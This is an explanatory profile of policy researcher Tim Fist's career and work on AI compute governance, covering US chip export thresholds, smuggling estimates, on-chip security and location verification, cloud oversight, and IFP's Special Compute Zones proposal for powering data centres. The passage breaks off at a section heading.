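# Tim Fist: from engineering to AI compute policy at CNAS and the Institute for Progress

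## What did Tim Fist do before he worked on AI policy?

Tim Fist is an Australian engineer who works on AI policy in Washington. He focuses on compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. He is Director of Emerging Technology Policy at the Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, and a senior adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's profile, *Tim Fist*, also lists him as a doctoral candidate in engineering at the University of Oxford. IFP's *Emerging Technology* page still listed him as director alongside a report dated August 6, 2026.

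Fist works on compute governance, which means using control over, or knowledge about, compute to shape who can build and run advanced AI, and how. Before that, he worked in software engineering and then at a company that made AI hardware. His hosts tend to present this technical background as his main qualification.

Nearly all the biographical facts here come from short profiles posted by his employers and hosts. People usually supply such profiles themselves, and several of these share whole sentences, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be.

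### Aerospace, machine learning and Eliiza

The fullest account of the early years is SEMI's *Tim F.*, a 2023 profile on the site of the chip industry's trade association. Fist studied at Monash University in Australia, where he took an honours degree in aerospace engineering and a BA in political science. (SEMI gives the engineering degree as a BA too, which is probably a slip.)

He then worked as a machine learning engineer, building software that learns patterns from data and making it run reliably for customers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's affiliate profile, *Tim Fist*, puts this period at four years. He spent at least part of it at Eliiza, which SEMI describes as a machine learning consultancy, listing him as Head of Product. IFP's *Tim Fist* describes Eliiza as an AI software company and lists him as a Senior Machine Learning Engineer. He may well have held both jobs,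 one after the other, but no profile gives the order.

According to SEMI, Fist worked on AI systems for Fortune 500 companies and on software for agriculture, finance, telecommunications and space navigation, including code "currently being used on a satellite in orbit". ITIF's later profile uses the same phrase, so it is unclear whether the satellite still runs the code. None of the profiles names a client or the satellite, identifies which part of any system Fist wrote himself, or gives the dates of each job.

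According to the profiles, Fist spent some years as an engineer applying machine learning in several industries. None of the profiles mentions research on the very large models that his later policy work concerns. His next employer's work was much closer to that subject.

### Fathom Radiant

Fathom Radiant began as Fathom Computing, a Silicon Valley startup that wanted to compute with light. Feldman (2018) reported in *Optical Computing Startup Demos Training of Neural Networks* that the company had trained several small networks on a prototype. The company claimed that one of its "Light Processing Units" could potentially do the deep learning work of an entire supercomputer. It expected its first systems in a couple of years and planned to offer them to researchers through the cloud.

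By the time of Built In Colorado's company listing, *Fathom Radiant*, the firm had changed its plan and was combining optics with electronics. Its main product was an interconnect, which carries data between chips. Electronic chips would apparently do the arithmetic, while light carried the results between them. The firm had its headquarters in Boulder, 39 employees, and money from Khosla Ventures and Jeff Bezos.

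Interconnect matters because no single AI chip (a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks) can train a large model in a reasonable time. Developers use thousands at once, and they have two main ways to split the work:

- Each chip, or group of chips, holds a full copy of the model and studies a different slice of the training data. After every step the copies have to agree on how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that training tunes. Every chip therefore sends out its proposed adjustments and receives everyone else's.

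- The chips hold different pieces of one model. Developers have no choice about this once the model outgrows a chip's memory. A model with 175 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 350 gigabytes, while Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, holds at most 80. The chips then pass intermediate results to one another in the middle of each calculation.

Large training runs combine the two. In both cases, a chip does no useful work while it waits for data, and past some point adding chips mostly adds waiting. The speed of the links therefore limits how well many chips can work as one machine.

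Electrical links are also limited by geometry, because the wires leave the chip at its edge. Doubling the width of a square chip quadruples the area for processors but only doubles the edge, so each processor has half as much edge for communication. Lightwave's *Lightmatter's Harris on electrical bottlenecks for scaling AI with optics* touches on this problem in connection with Lightmatter, another optical hardware company. Optical links can carry more data through the same length of edge, and over longer distances with less power.

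Fathom Radiant's entry in a trade directory, the Colorado Photonics Industry Association's *Fathom Radiant*, says that the company exists to close the gap in scale between artificial neural networks and the human brain. It puts the brain at roughly 125 trillion synapses, orders of magnitude more than the connections in the largest networks of the time. The comparison is loose, since synapses and parameters are quite different, but it shows that the company was betting on scale as the route to human-level AI.

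Fathom Radiant also presented itself as a safety project. In a job advertisement titled *Senior Electrical Engineer*, it said its goal was to build the hardware "that enables the development of safe artificial general intelligence". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly a system that matches people across most mental tasks.) Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote in a forum biography that the company was aiming at "beneficial AGI" and that he had set it up as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit.

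A forum poster objected in *What is Fathom Radiant's theory of change?* that they could see how a faster, larger machine would make AI models more capable, but not how it would make them safer. Neither the job advertisement nor Andregg's biography explains how it would improve safety.

People considering jobs there heard a second-hand answer, which was that the company would sell hardware cheaply to AI developers with good safety practices, and charge careless ones more or refuse to sell to them. One sceptic replied that the research still went into making AI more capable, and that refusing to sell a machine is hardly better than never having built it.

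The pricing idea has some merit, but a supplier only has leverage over AI labs if its product is much better than anything else they can buy, and such a product also speeds up AI progress a good deal. If rivals would have built something similar anyway, Fathom Radiant did little to speed up progress, but a lab that disliked its terms could buy elsewhere. One rival, Lightmatter, has raised $850 million, according to Lightwave. The plan works best if the company has a real but temporary lead, uses it to favour careful labs, and the benefit of giving those labs an advantage outweighs the general speed-up. It is doubtful that Fathom Radiant was ever in that position, and there is no sign in its public material that it tried the pricing scheme on a customer.

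Fist's own part in this is unclear because the profiles describe his job differently. SEMI, CNAS's *Tim Fist* (June 2024) and *Timothy Fist* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, all give his title as "Head of Strategy & Governance", while IFP gives "Head of Strategy". The Oxford group's profile says he led a strategy team but doesn't name the company, and ITIF's refers to "engineering and policy roles". These probably describe the same job, or one that changed over time, though only ITIF mentions engineering at the company.

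The word "governance" in the longest title suggests that he was partly responsible for answering the safety question. If so, he was already thinking about how controlling hardware might influence AI developers' behaviour, but from the seller's side. No public document shows what he proposed or what hardware, if any, he worked on.

Some career advisers encourage moving from there into policy. *Expert in AI hardware*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on high-impact careers, recommends that those with the right skills apply hardware knowledge to AI governance. It also warns of "a real possibility of causing harm in this field".

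### Why governments regulate chips

An AI system needs compute, data and software, and compute is the easiest of the three for a government to control. Anyone who has a program or a dataset can copy it for almost nothing and send it abroad in minutes. A chip is a physical object, so customs officers can stop it at a border, its owner can use it in only one place at a time, and a regulator can count how many a company has bought. Advanced AI chips also cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Only a handful of firms can design them and even fewer can manufacture them, so a government has few companies to supervise.

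The control is far from complete. A box of chips is small enough to smuggle, a customer abroad can rent computing power over the internet, and better software gets more out of the same hardware. Still, chips are also easier to regulate because their makers publish numbers for them.

The US government bases its export controls, the rules that require a licence to sell certain goods to certain countries or buyers, on these numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, explained the October 2022 controls by saying that the United States had been content to stay some distance ahead of its competitors in key technologies but now wanted as large a lead as possible. When asked which definition of AI the agency had used, Kendler answered that the controls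 depend on the chip's technical parameters, not on any definition of AI.

### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to China, with a presumption that the agency would refuse most applications. The requirement applied only to a chip that met two conditions together:

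- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding up both directions and leaving out traffic with ordinary working memory.

- Its processing speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses to represent each number. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a raw count of operations would depend heavily on which precision the manufacturer chose to advertise. Multiplying by bit length corrects for this. In the agency's example, 600 TOPS at 8 bits and 300 TOPS at 16 bits both give 4,800. BIS uses the highest speed listed in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, but ignores the higher figures that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data.

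Nvidia's A100 shows how this worked. Nvidia rates it at 312 TOPS for 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. It therefore met both conditions, though only just, and selling it to China now required a licence. (By then Nvidia and its competitor AMD had already announced that letters from BIS restricted their sales of the A100 and several other chips. Kendler declined to comment on the letters.)

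Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. It had the same processing speed, but Nvidia slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so the A800 did not need one.

For many training runs, the A800 was likely close to a full substitute for the A100, despite its slower links. In a simplified case, several chips each train a copy of a model with 10 billion parameters. The adjustments after each step take up about 20 gigabytes, and under a common method of sharing them, every chip sends about 40. This takes about 0.13 seconds on an A100, which sends 300 gigabytes per second (half of its two-way total), and 0.2 seconds on an A800, which sends 200. If the arithmetic in each step takes a few seconds, the difference is minor, and engineers can hide some of it by sending data while the chip is still calculating.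 The slowdown would be larger when one model is split across many chips, because they exchange data more often. But these fast links only join chips within a server, typically eight of them, and traffic between servers goes over slower networks in any case.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023. The rule replaced the old test for chips and extended the licence requirement well beyond China, to many other countries that the United States regards as security or arms-control concerns. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the main technical changes were that BIS dropped interconnect speed as a criterion and added a measure called performance density.

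The new test starts from total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second. Neural networks consist largely of these steps, and the formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations. For both the A100 and the A800, the result is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as under the old formula. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres.

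The stricter tier of the 2023 rule covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The A800 falls under it on TPP alone, and its slower links no longer make any difference. Export Compliance Daily reported the limits for a lower tier, which covers two further groups of chips:

- those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92

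- those with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92

BIS's reason for going this far down was that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

The density measure addresses a different workaround, selling several small chips in place of one restricted chip. Suppose Nvidia had cut the A100 design, which has an area of 826 square millimetres, into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but its density would still be about 6.04, so all three would need a licence. If the design were cut into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and fall outside the rule, but the buyer would have to connect many more chips. The 2023 test does not count the speed of those connections or of a chip's memory.

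## What did he work on at CNAS, and what became of it?

Fist had joined the Technology and National Security Program at CNAS by 2023, when SEMI listed him as a fellow there. By June 2024 his main job was at IFP, and CNAS listed him as a senior adjunct fellow, an outside affiliation. He has kept that position, so his CNAS publications continue after the move.

Most of them deal with one weakness in the export controls. The 2022 and 2023 rules define precisely which chips need a licence, but BIS has little idea where a chip goes once it has left the United States.

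### Chip smuggling

In 2023, Fist co-wrote an early article on the problem, *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls*, in Foreign Policy. It cited press reports that blacklisted Chinese organisations, including the country's top nuclear weapons lab, were getting restricted chips through smuggling and cloud rentals. Reporters had also heard that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China. That figure may include chips that Chinese firms bought legally before the October 2022 controls, so it is a poor measure of smuggling.

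In October 2023, CNAS published *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, which Fist wrote with Erich Grunewald, then an associate researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. According to IAPS, Fist led the work. The paper built on *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), a study of possible smuggling routes and quantities from a few weeks earlier.

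Fist and Grunewald guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of controlled chips into China in 2023, or perhaps a few thousand. They expected the trade to grow because AI was becoming more valuable to the Chinese state and there would be more banned chips in the world to divert. The gap between legal and banned chips would also widen, since the legal limits were fixed while the best chips kept improving. Their simulations suggested that a concerted effort could bring in from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year, most likely thousands to tens of thousands. Since a lab needs thousands of chips or more to train a leading model, they wanted to hold the flow to tens or hundreds a year.

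Their main proposal was a registry of exported chips and random inspections. Every two weeks, BIS would draw chip IDs from the registry and tell the owners to mail those chips to a nearby US government office. Staff would check the IDs, look for signs of tampering and send the chips back within a day or two. The deadline for mailing the chips would have to be too short for anyone to bring one back from China.

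The number of inspections depends on how big a loss BIS wants to catch. If there are S chips abroad and N of them are missing, each random draw has a probability N/S of picking a missing one. The chance that n draws all fail to pick one is (1 − N/S)ⁿ. To find at least one missing chip with probability p, BIS therefore needs

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 of a million chips abroad were missing, inspectors would need to check a random sample of 229 to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year. Fist and Grunewald estimate that a full programme would cost about $11 million a year, mostly for staff.

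The scheme needs few inspections because it is meant to detect only large losses. If 500 of the million chips were missing all year, 460 inspections would have about one chance in five of finding a missing chip. If inspectors found none missing, it would be unlikely that someone had assembled a large smuggled cluster, but that would be weak evidence that smuggling had fallen to the level Fist and Grunewald wanted.

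In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The new median was about eleven times higher than in their 2023 model, where a concerted effort had even odds of bringing in more than 12,500 chips that year.

They got the estimate from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range and records the spread of results. They modelled two routes. In one, front companies outside China buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia place larger orders with manufacturers and pass on some of the chips.

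For the first route, they needed to know how many sellers there were in China and how many chips each sold. *The Wall Street Journal* had identified about 70 sellers and verified 25 of them, and the authors' own searches found a similar number. They used a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

The range of sales per seller affects the estimate far more than the number of sellers does. Seventy sellers at 17 chips a month would move about 14,000 a year, while seventy at 1,000 a month would move 840,000. Press reports, the main evidence on sales, are more likely to pick up large deals, which would push the estimate up, but they may miss the most professional smugglers entirely, which would push it down. I would therefore treat 140,000 as an informed guess at the order of magnitude.

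Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for controlled chips and servers on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though some listings were probably fake. If the simulation is roughly right, smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the computing capacity for AI training that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the arrest in March 2026 of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two colleagues. Prosecutors allege that they diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China between 2024 and 2025. One smuggling deal reported in the press involved 2,400 chips for $120 million, and at that price the servers would hold about 50,000 chips. If the allegations hold up, the bottom of the 2024 range is probably too low. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*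 quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, telling reporters in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of the company's AI chips being smuggled to China, a claim that the case makes harder to maintain.

BIS had few means to stop such a trade. It spent about $55 million a year on enforcing all its export controls, while the profits from just three reported smuggling cases came to about $140 million. Grunewald and Fist recommended that:

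- chip companies and their distributors check buyers more thoroughly

- BIS require a notification whenever more than 100 controlled chips change owner or location abroad

- intelligence agencies map smuggling networks and share leads with BIS

- Congress reward whistleblowers, and let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf for a share of the penalty

- Congress raise the agency's budget from $191 million to $313 million

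- chip designers add location verification, a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is

### Secure, Governable Chips

Location verification is one form of on-chip governance, which uses security features built into AI chips to enforce or verify rules about the chips' location or use. Fist helped develop the idea in *Secure, Governable Chips*, which CNAS released with IAPS in January 2024. His co-authors were Onni Aarne of IAPS and Caleb Withers, whom Lawfare lists as a research associate in the same CNAS programme.

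Their design puts a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. It would work like this:

1. The module checks that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware, is genuine and up to date. If someone finds a flaw in the firmware, owners have to install the repair to keep using the chip.

2. Where the rules require one, the module also checks for an operating licence. This is a digital key for that particular chip, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically.

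3. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating. An authority that learns of a smuggled chip can refuse to renew its key.

4. The chip can also back up its owner's claims about a job, such as how much computation a training run used. It does the work in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which can vouch for the claim without revealing the owner's code or data.

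Much of this already exists. Apple uses on-chip security to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But commercial versions rarely have to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in a laboratory, as a smuggler's customer might.

Aarne, Fist and Withers therefore proposed adding the security in stages. Firmware updates could add an early form of operating licence to chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling. The next step would be tamper-evident chips, which are permanently marked by any interference, so occasional inspections would be enough. Fully tamper-proof chips would come last and make most inspections unnecessary. They estimated that leading firms could develop adequate security in 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would take about four more years to become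 widespread enough to matter for international agreements.

They wanted the White House to set up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, with staff from the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. The group would work to get these mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre AI chips. They also recommended public prizes for finding security flaws in existing chips.

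Chip firms would have to do most of the engineering, and Fist and his co-authors suggested rewarding them with market access. If a firm built in a specified set of features, the Commerce Department would promise, for example, to be more lenient with low-risk customers in China or not to extend the controls to new countries. This would cost the Treasury nothing, and export restrictions had cost the firms a lot of revenue. But a firm would have to spend years on development in return for a promise about future export policy, which has changed several times since 2022. The offer also loses its appeal if the government opens the same markets without asking for anything in return.

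CNAS followed up in December 2024 with a primer on hardware-enabled mechanisms, another name for the same family of features. It gave Apple's Secure Enclave as an example of good design. This security module in iPhones and MacBooks ensures that only legitimate software runs on the device and protects the customer's privacy. The bad example was the National Security Agency's Clipper chip of the 1990s, which encrypted phone calls but gave the government a way to listen in. The comparison is useful because critics of on-chip governance usually have something like the Clipper chip in mind.

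In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) took the idea in a more ambitious direction, proposing flexible hardware guarantees as a basis for international agreements on AI.

### Governing Through the Cloud

Chip controls do not cover customers who rent computing power without taking possession of a chip. Fist addressed this gap in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a March 2024 paper he wrote with compute governance researcher Lennart Heim, Janet Egan (now a senior fellow at CNAS), and several others.

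They argued that cloud companies could act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks help enforce financial rules. The companies would secure AI models and infrastructure against theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers were doing, and enforce the rules by cutting off violators.

A provider can do some of this without looking at a customer's code or data. It knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, and the pattern of activity can help distinguish a large training run from everyday use of a finished model. If a customer rented 10,000 H100s for 90 days and each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is well below the 10²⁶ operations above which President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs.

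Such records show how much computing a customer did, but not what the model is for or whether it is dangerous. A customer could also divide the work among several providers, or move to one in a country with looser rules. The paper therefore treated international cooperation as essential, and customer confidentiality as a serious constraint on verification. The American version did not last long, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

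### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

Fist has continued to work on chip security, which is also the subject of his Oxford doctorate, according to ITIF. In Washington, location verification has made the most progress, partly because it requires much less of the hardware than an operating licence does.

In the version Grunewald and Fist favour, a trusted server sends the chip a query and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the query is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, such a chip cannot be in mainland China. Because the owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than light allows, the method can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away.

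The method works less well close to a border. Taipei is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese mainland, so a server there could confirm that a chip was outside the mainland only if the chip replied in under about two milliseconds. Ordinary network delays could easily push an honest owner's chip over that limit, and companies would need many servers to keep such failures rare.

In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Fist said location checks would give only a general, country-level location. But he said that at present "BIS has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once they are overseas. The checks would separate the chips that are very likely still in legitimate hands from "ones that warrant further investigation". On this view, a chip that fails to respond is a lead for investigators, and the check can be useful without being foolproof.

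The lawmaker in that story was Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips himself. He originally wanted rules both for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up. Ten days after the story, he and seven colleagues introduced the Chip Security Act in the House, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. The bill focused on the location of chips. Grunewald and Fist's 2025 report did not prompt it, since the report came out a month later. It is unclear how much the drafters took from the 2024 work on chip security.

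Nvidia publicly attacked the broader idea. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that back doors and kill switches would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks in one of its chips and cited the American tracking proposals.

The security objection is strong against operating licences, because anyone who stole the renewal keys or found a way to block renewals might be able to shut down data centres around the world. It is much weaker against a feature that only answers a timed query. In Grunewald and Fist's design, the chip's owner chooses when to run the check, and the designer learns only its rough location. The bill's drafters tried to distinguish between the two. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft bans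 features that degrade cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process, and puts off more invasive measures until after a feasibility study.

Better drafting does less to win buyers' trust. Foreign buyers may distrust a chip feature that the US government ordered, however little it reveals, and China has an interest in encouraging that distrust. How much this matters depends on whether buyers have a good alternative. Grunewald and Fist judged in 2025 that the best banned American chip was two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese one.

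Tampering could also defeat a location check. The check has to establish that a particular chip sent the reply, so the chip normally signs it with a secret key. Someone who extracted the key could have another device answer from an approved country. Extracting keys from thousands of chips one by one would be expensive, but a flaw in shared firmware might compromise all of them at once. The 2024 report's warning about hardening existing security therefore applies here too, though a check that caught only the less capable smugglers would still give BIS more information than it has now.

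In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replied that prototypes already run on H100s and that Nvidia had called software-based verification technically feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster recalled that Nvidia representatives reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

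The bill has become less strict. The 2025 version would have required location verification within six months. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" does not mean random, and that owners who know when auditors are coming can prepare. The objection is sound. Fist and Grunewald built their 2023 scheme around random selection and short notice, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly passed audits with dummy equipment. If Commerce settled for scheduled audits, the law would do much less than Fist has argued for.

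The bill's prospects improved in November 2026, after allegations that Huang had a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Supporters want to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still weighing chip legislation on December 3, when Huang was due before a Senate committee.

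Foster has a stricter bill in mind for the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. Aarne, Fist and Withers described a similar operating licence in 2024.

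## What has he led at the Institute for Progress?

Fist began at IFP by working on how to get enough AI chips running in the United States. At CNAS, he had worked mostly on keeping AI chips away from barred buyers.

The Federation of American Scientists lists Caleb Watney as co-founder and co-CEO of the Institute for Progress (IFP). According to IFP, its staff work on the organisation of science, high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. They look for issues where success would matter a lot, there is an opening for progress now, and few others are working. IFP's funders include the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation. It takes no money from corporations or foreign governments, which is useful because its advice affects chipmakers, AI labs and power companies.

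The Institute for Progress dates Fist's first publication there to June 10, 2024. He started as a senior technology fellow, a title still used in the text of his MATS profile. By March 4, 2025, he was director of emerging technology policy, the title used in the Lawfare podcast *Tim Fist and Arnab Datta on the Race to Build AI Infrastructure* (Frazier, Fist and colleagues, 2025). His profiles don't explain the move from CNAS.

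### Compute in America

Fist's first large project at IFP was a series on building AI data centres, which *Compute in America* (2024) introduced. Brian Potter, a senior infrastructure fellow, wrote the first part, *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024). Fist wrote the other two with Arnab Datta, who is IFP's director of infrastructure policy and also works at the economic policy group Employ America. IFP published their analysis of the problem in October 2024 and their policy plan, *Special Compute Zones*, in February 2025.

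Potter explained why electricity had become the limit. A typical rack of servers uses 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips uses 120. For years data centres had offset much of their growth by wasting less power. In 2007 a large one used about 1.5 watts for cooling and other overheads for every watt of computing, but the best now use about 0.1, so there is little waste left to cut. Developers can build a data centre in a year or two, but its power supply may take three years or never come.

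Fist and Datta started from the compute used to train leading models, which was growing about fivefold a year. In principle, developers could meet some of this growth without larger clusters (groups of linked chips that work on one job). Perfect use of every chip would cut the cluster size they need by a factor of 2.5. Longer training runs would cut it by another 4.4, but beyond about 14 months a developer does better to wait and start with newer chips. Together the two give a factor of 11, and growth at fivefold a year uses that up in

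ln 11 / ln 5 ≈ 1.5 years

After that, clusters have to grow. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 chips drawing about 30 megawatts. Fist and Datta expected the largest clusters of 2030 to have around a million chips and draw 5 gigawatts, as much as several large nuclear reactors produce. That is 5 kilowatts per chip, about three times what an H100 needed with its server and cooling, so the forecast assumes either chips that draw much more power or clusters of well over a million chips.

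Fist and Datta also estimated that AI data centres worldwide would need 130 gigawatts more power by 2030, while American generation would grow by only 30 gigawatts. This comparison is weaker than the argument about clusters because it sets world demand against American supply and uses the highest of five estimates, which went as low as about 20 gigawatts. The chip forecast behind it also has an arithmetic problem. They start from 4.8 million AI chips in 2023 and assume growth of 50 percent a year, which gives about 82 million in 2030, but they report around 40 million. Still, if companies built all the data centres in the United States, even the lowest estimate would take up about two-thirds of the new supply, which factories and electric cars also need.

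### Why power is hard to get

AI companies care much more about getting power quickly and around the clock than about its price. By Fist and Datta's figures, a data centre costs about $45,000 per H100 to build, or $11,250 a year over the chip's four-year life, while the chip's electricity costs about $550 a year. Leaving a chip idle for a year therefore wastes about as much money as powering it for 20 years would cost.

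The grid is slow to provide that power. New transmission lines take ten years on average, mostly because of permits, and the country now builds about 500 miles of them a year, down from 4,000 in 2013. Fist and Datta therefore recommended generating power on site, or "behind the meter". They estimated minimum construction times of about three years for gas plants, four for next-generation geothermal and six for small modular reactors.

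They illustrate the scale with next-generation geothermal plants, which pump water through fractured hot rock and use the heat to generate electricity. One well carries water down, two bring it back up, and the three together yield about 10 megawatts. A 5-gigawatt cluster would need 500 such sets, or 1,500 wells. Crews would have to finish a set every three or four days to drill them all in five years.

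The American oil and gas industry could manage that, since it has drilled far more wells than this in each major shale region over five years, and about 61 percent of its workers have skills that carry over. Proving the technology is harder. Fervo, a leading geothermal company, had shown its design working at 3.5 megawatts, less than a thousandth of the target. A project begun when the plan came out in February 2025 would deliver power in early 2029 at the earliest, leaving little time to learn from a mid-sized plant before building the full one.

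Gas is the safer choice in the short run, but GE Vernova, the largest turbine maker, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. A gas plant also takes much longer to pay for itself than a set of chips lasts. Fist said in *Energy*, a ChinaTalk interview published in early 2025, that gas would probably be obsolete within about ten years.

Newer technologies have trouble raising money because nobody wants to bear the cost if a first plant runs late or over budget. Tech companies mostly sign contracts to buy power once it exists, which leaves that risk with the developer. NuScale, the first company with an approved small reactor design in the United States, had agreed to sell power to a group of Utah utilities at $59 per megawatt-hour. When material prices and interest rates rose, it asked for $89 and a commitment to buy more of the output, but the utilities refused and the project was canceled.

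### Special Compute Zones

Fist and Datta proposed that the federal government set up "Special Compute Zones", areas where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. These could be on federal land, at old coal plants that already have power lines, or above good geothermal rock. A White House "czar" would coordinate the agencies, which would rely on several existing powers:

- Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president make suppliers fill orders for national defence first. Data centres would move to the front of the queue for turbines and transformers.

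- Title III of the same act lets the government lend to projects that matter for defence. Fist and Datta argued that its wording would also let agencies shorten or skip reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). That law makes agencies study the environmental effects of major federal actions, including most building on federal land, and opponents can sue over the studies.

- Agencies can exempt whole categories of low-impact activity from full NEPA review. Fist and Datta wanted the Energy Department to do this for early spending such as design work and test drilling. At present a reactor developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars before it can draw on a federal loan.

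In return, companies would have to protect their models against theft. Fist and Datta aimed for level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which means withstanding routine operations by the best state hacking groups. They saw a market failure in security, because a lab that spends heavily on it risks falling behind one that doesn't, while the public bears much of the harm from a stolen model. Intelligence agencies would help screen staff, test defences and guard chip shipments.

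This resembles the scheme that job candidates heard about at Fathom Radiant, in which careful AI developers would get better access to something scarce. It has the same weakness, because a company that can find power elsewhere doesn't have to accept the conditions. xAI, for example, had already brought a data centre in Tennessee online with about 14 portable gas turbines. The government has more to offer than a hardware startup did, but only while its zones are the fastest place to build.

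### The executive orders of January and July 2025

President Biden signed an order on AI infrastructure in January 2025, between the second and third parts of the series. President Trump revoked it in July with an order of his own, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. Both orders overlap with the IFP plan, in different places:

| | Fist and Datta's plan | January order | July order |
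|---|---|---|---|
| Federal land for data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Natural gas | Yes | Only with carbon capture | Yes |
| Environmental review | Exemptions and waivers | Faster processing | New exemptions |
| Defense Production Act | Central | No | No |
| Security conditions for AI companies | Strict | A first set | None |

The July order came close to the plan on financing. It told agencies to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA review. But it offered companies faster permits without the plan's central condition, that they secure their models.

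It is hard to show that IFP caused any of this. Fist and Datta had suggested the zones, with minimum security requirements, three months before Biden's order, but by then the White House had already met with AI and power companies about help with permitting. Ben Della Rocca, who led the work on that order, told ChinaTalk that he attributed it to the growth in training compute, which many people were tracking. Fist told Frazier and colleagues that the plan's main idea featured prominently in the order, but did not claim credit for it. The July order's support for gas and for lighter review fits the Trump administration's wider energy policy, and Anthropic also complained to policymakers about years of permitting delay.

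### Objections, and the start of the build-out

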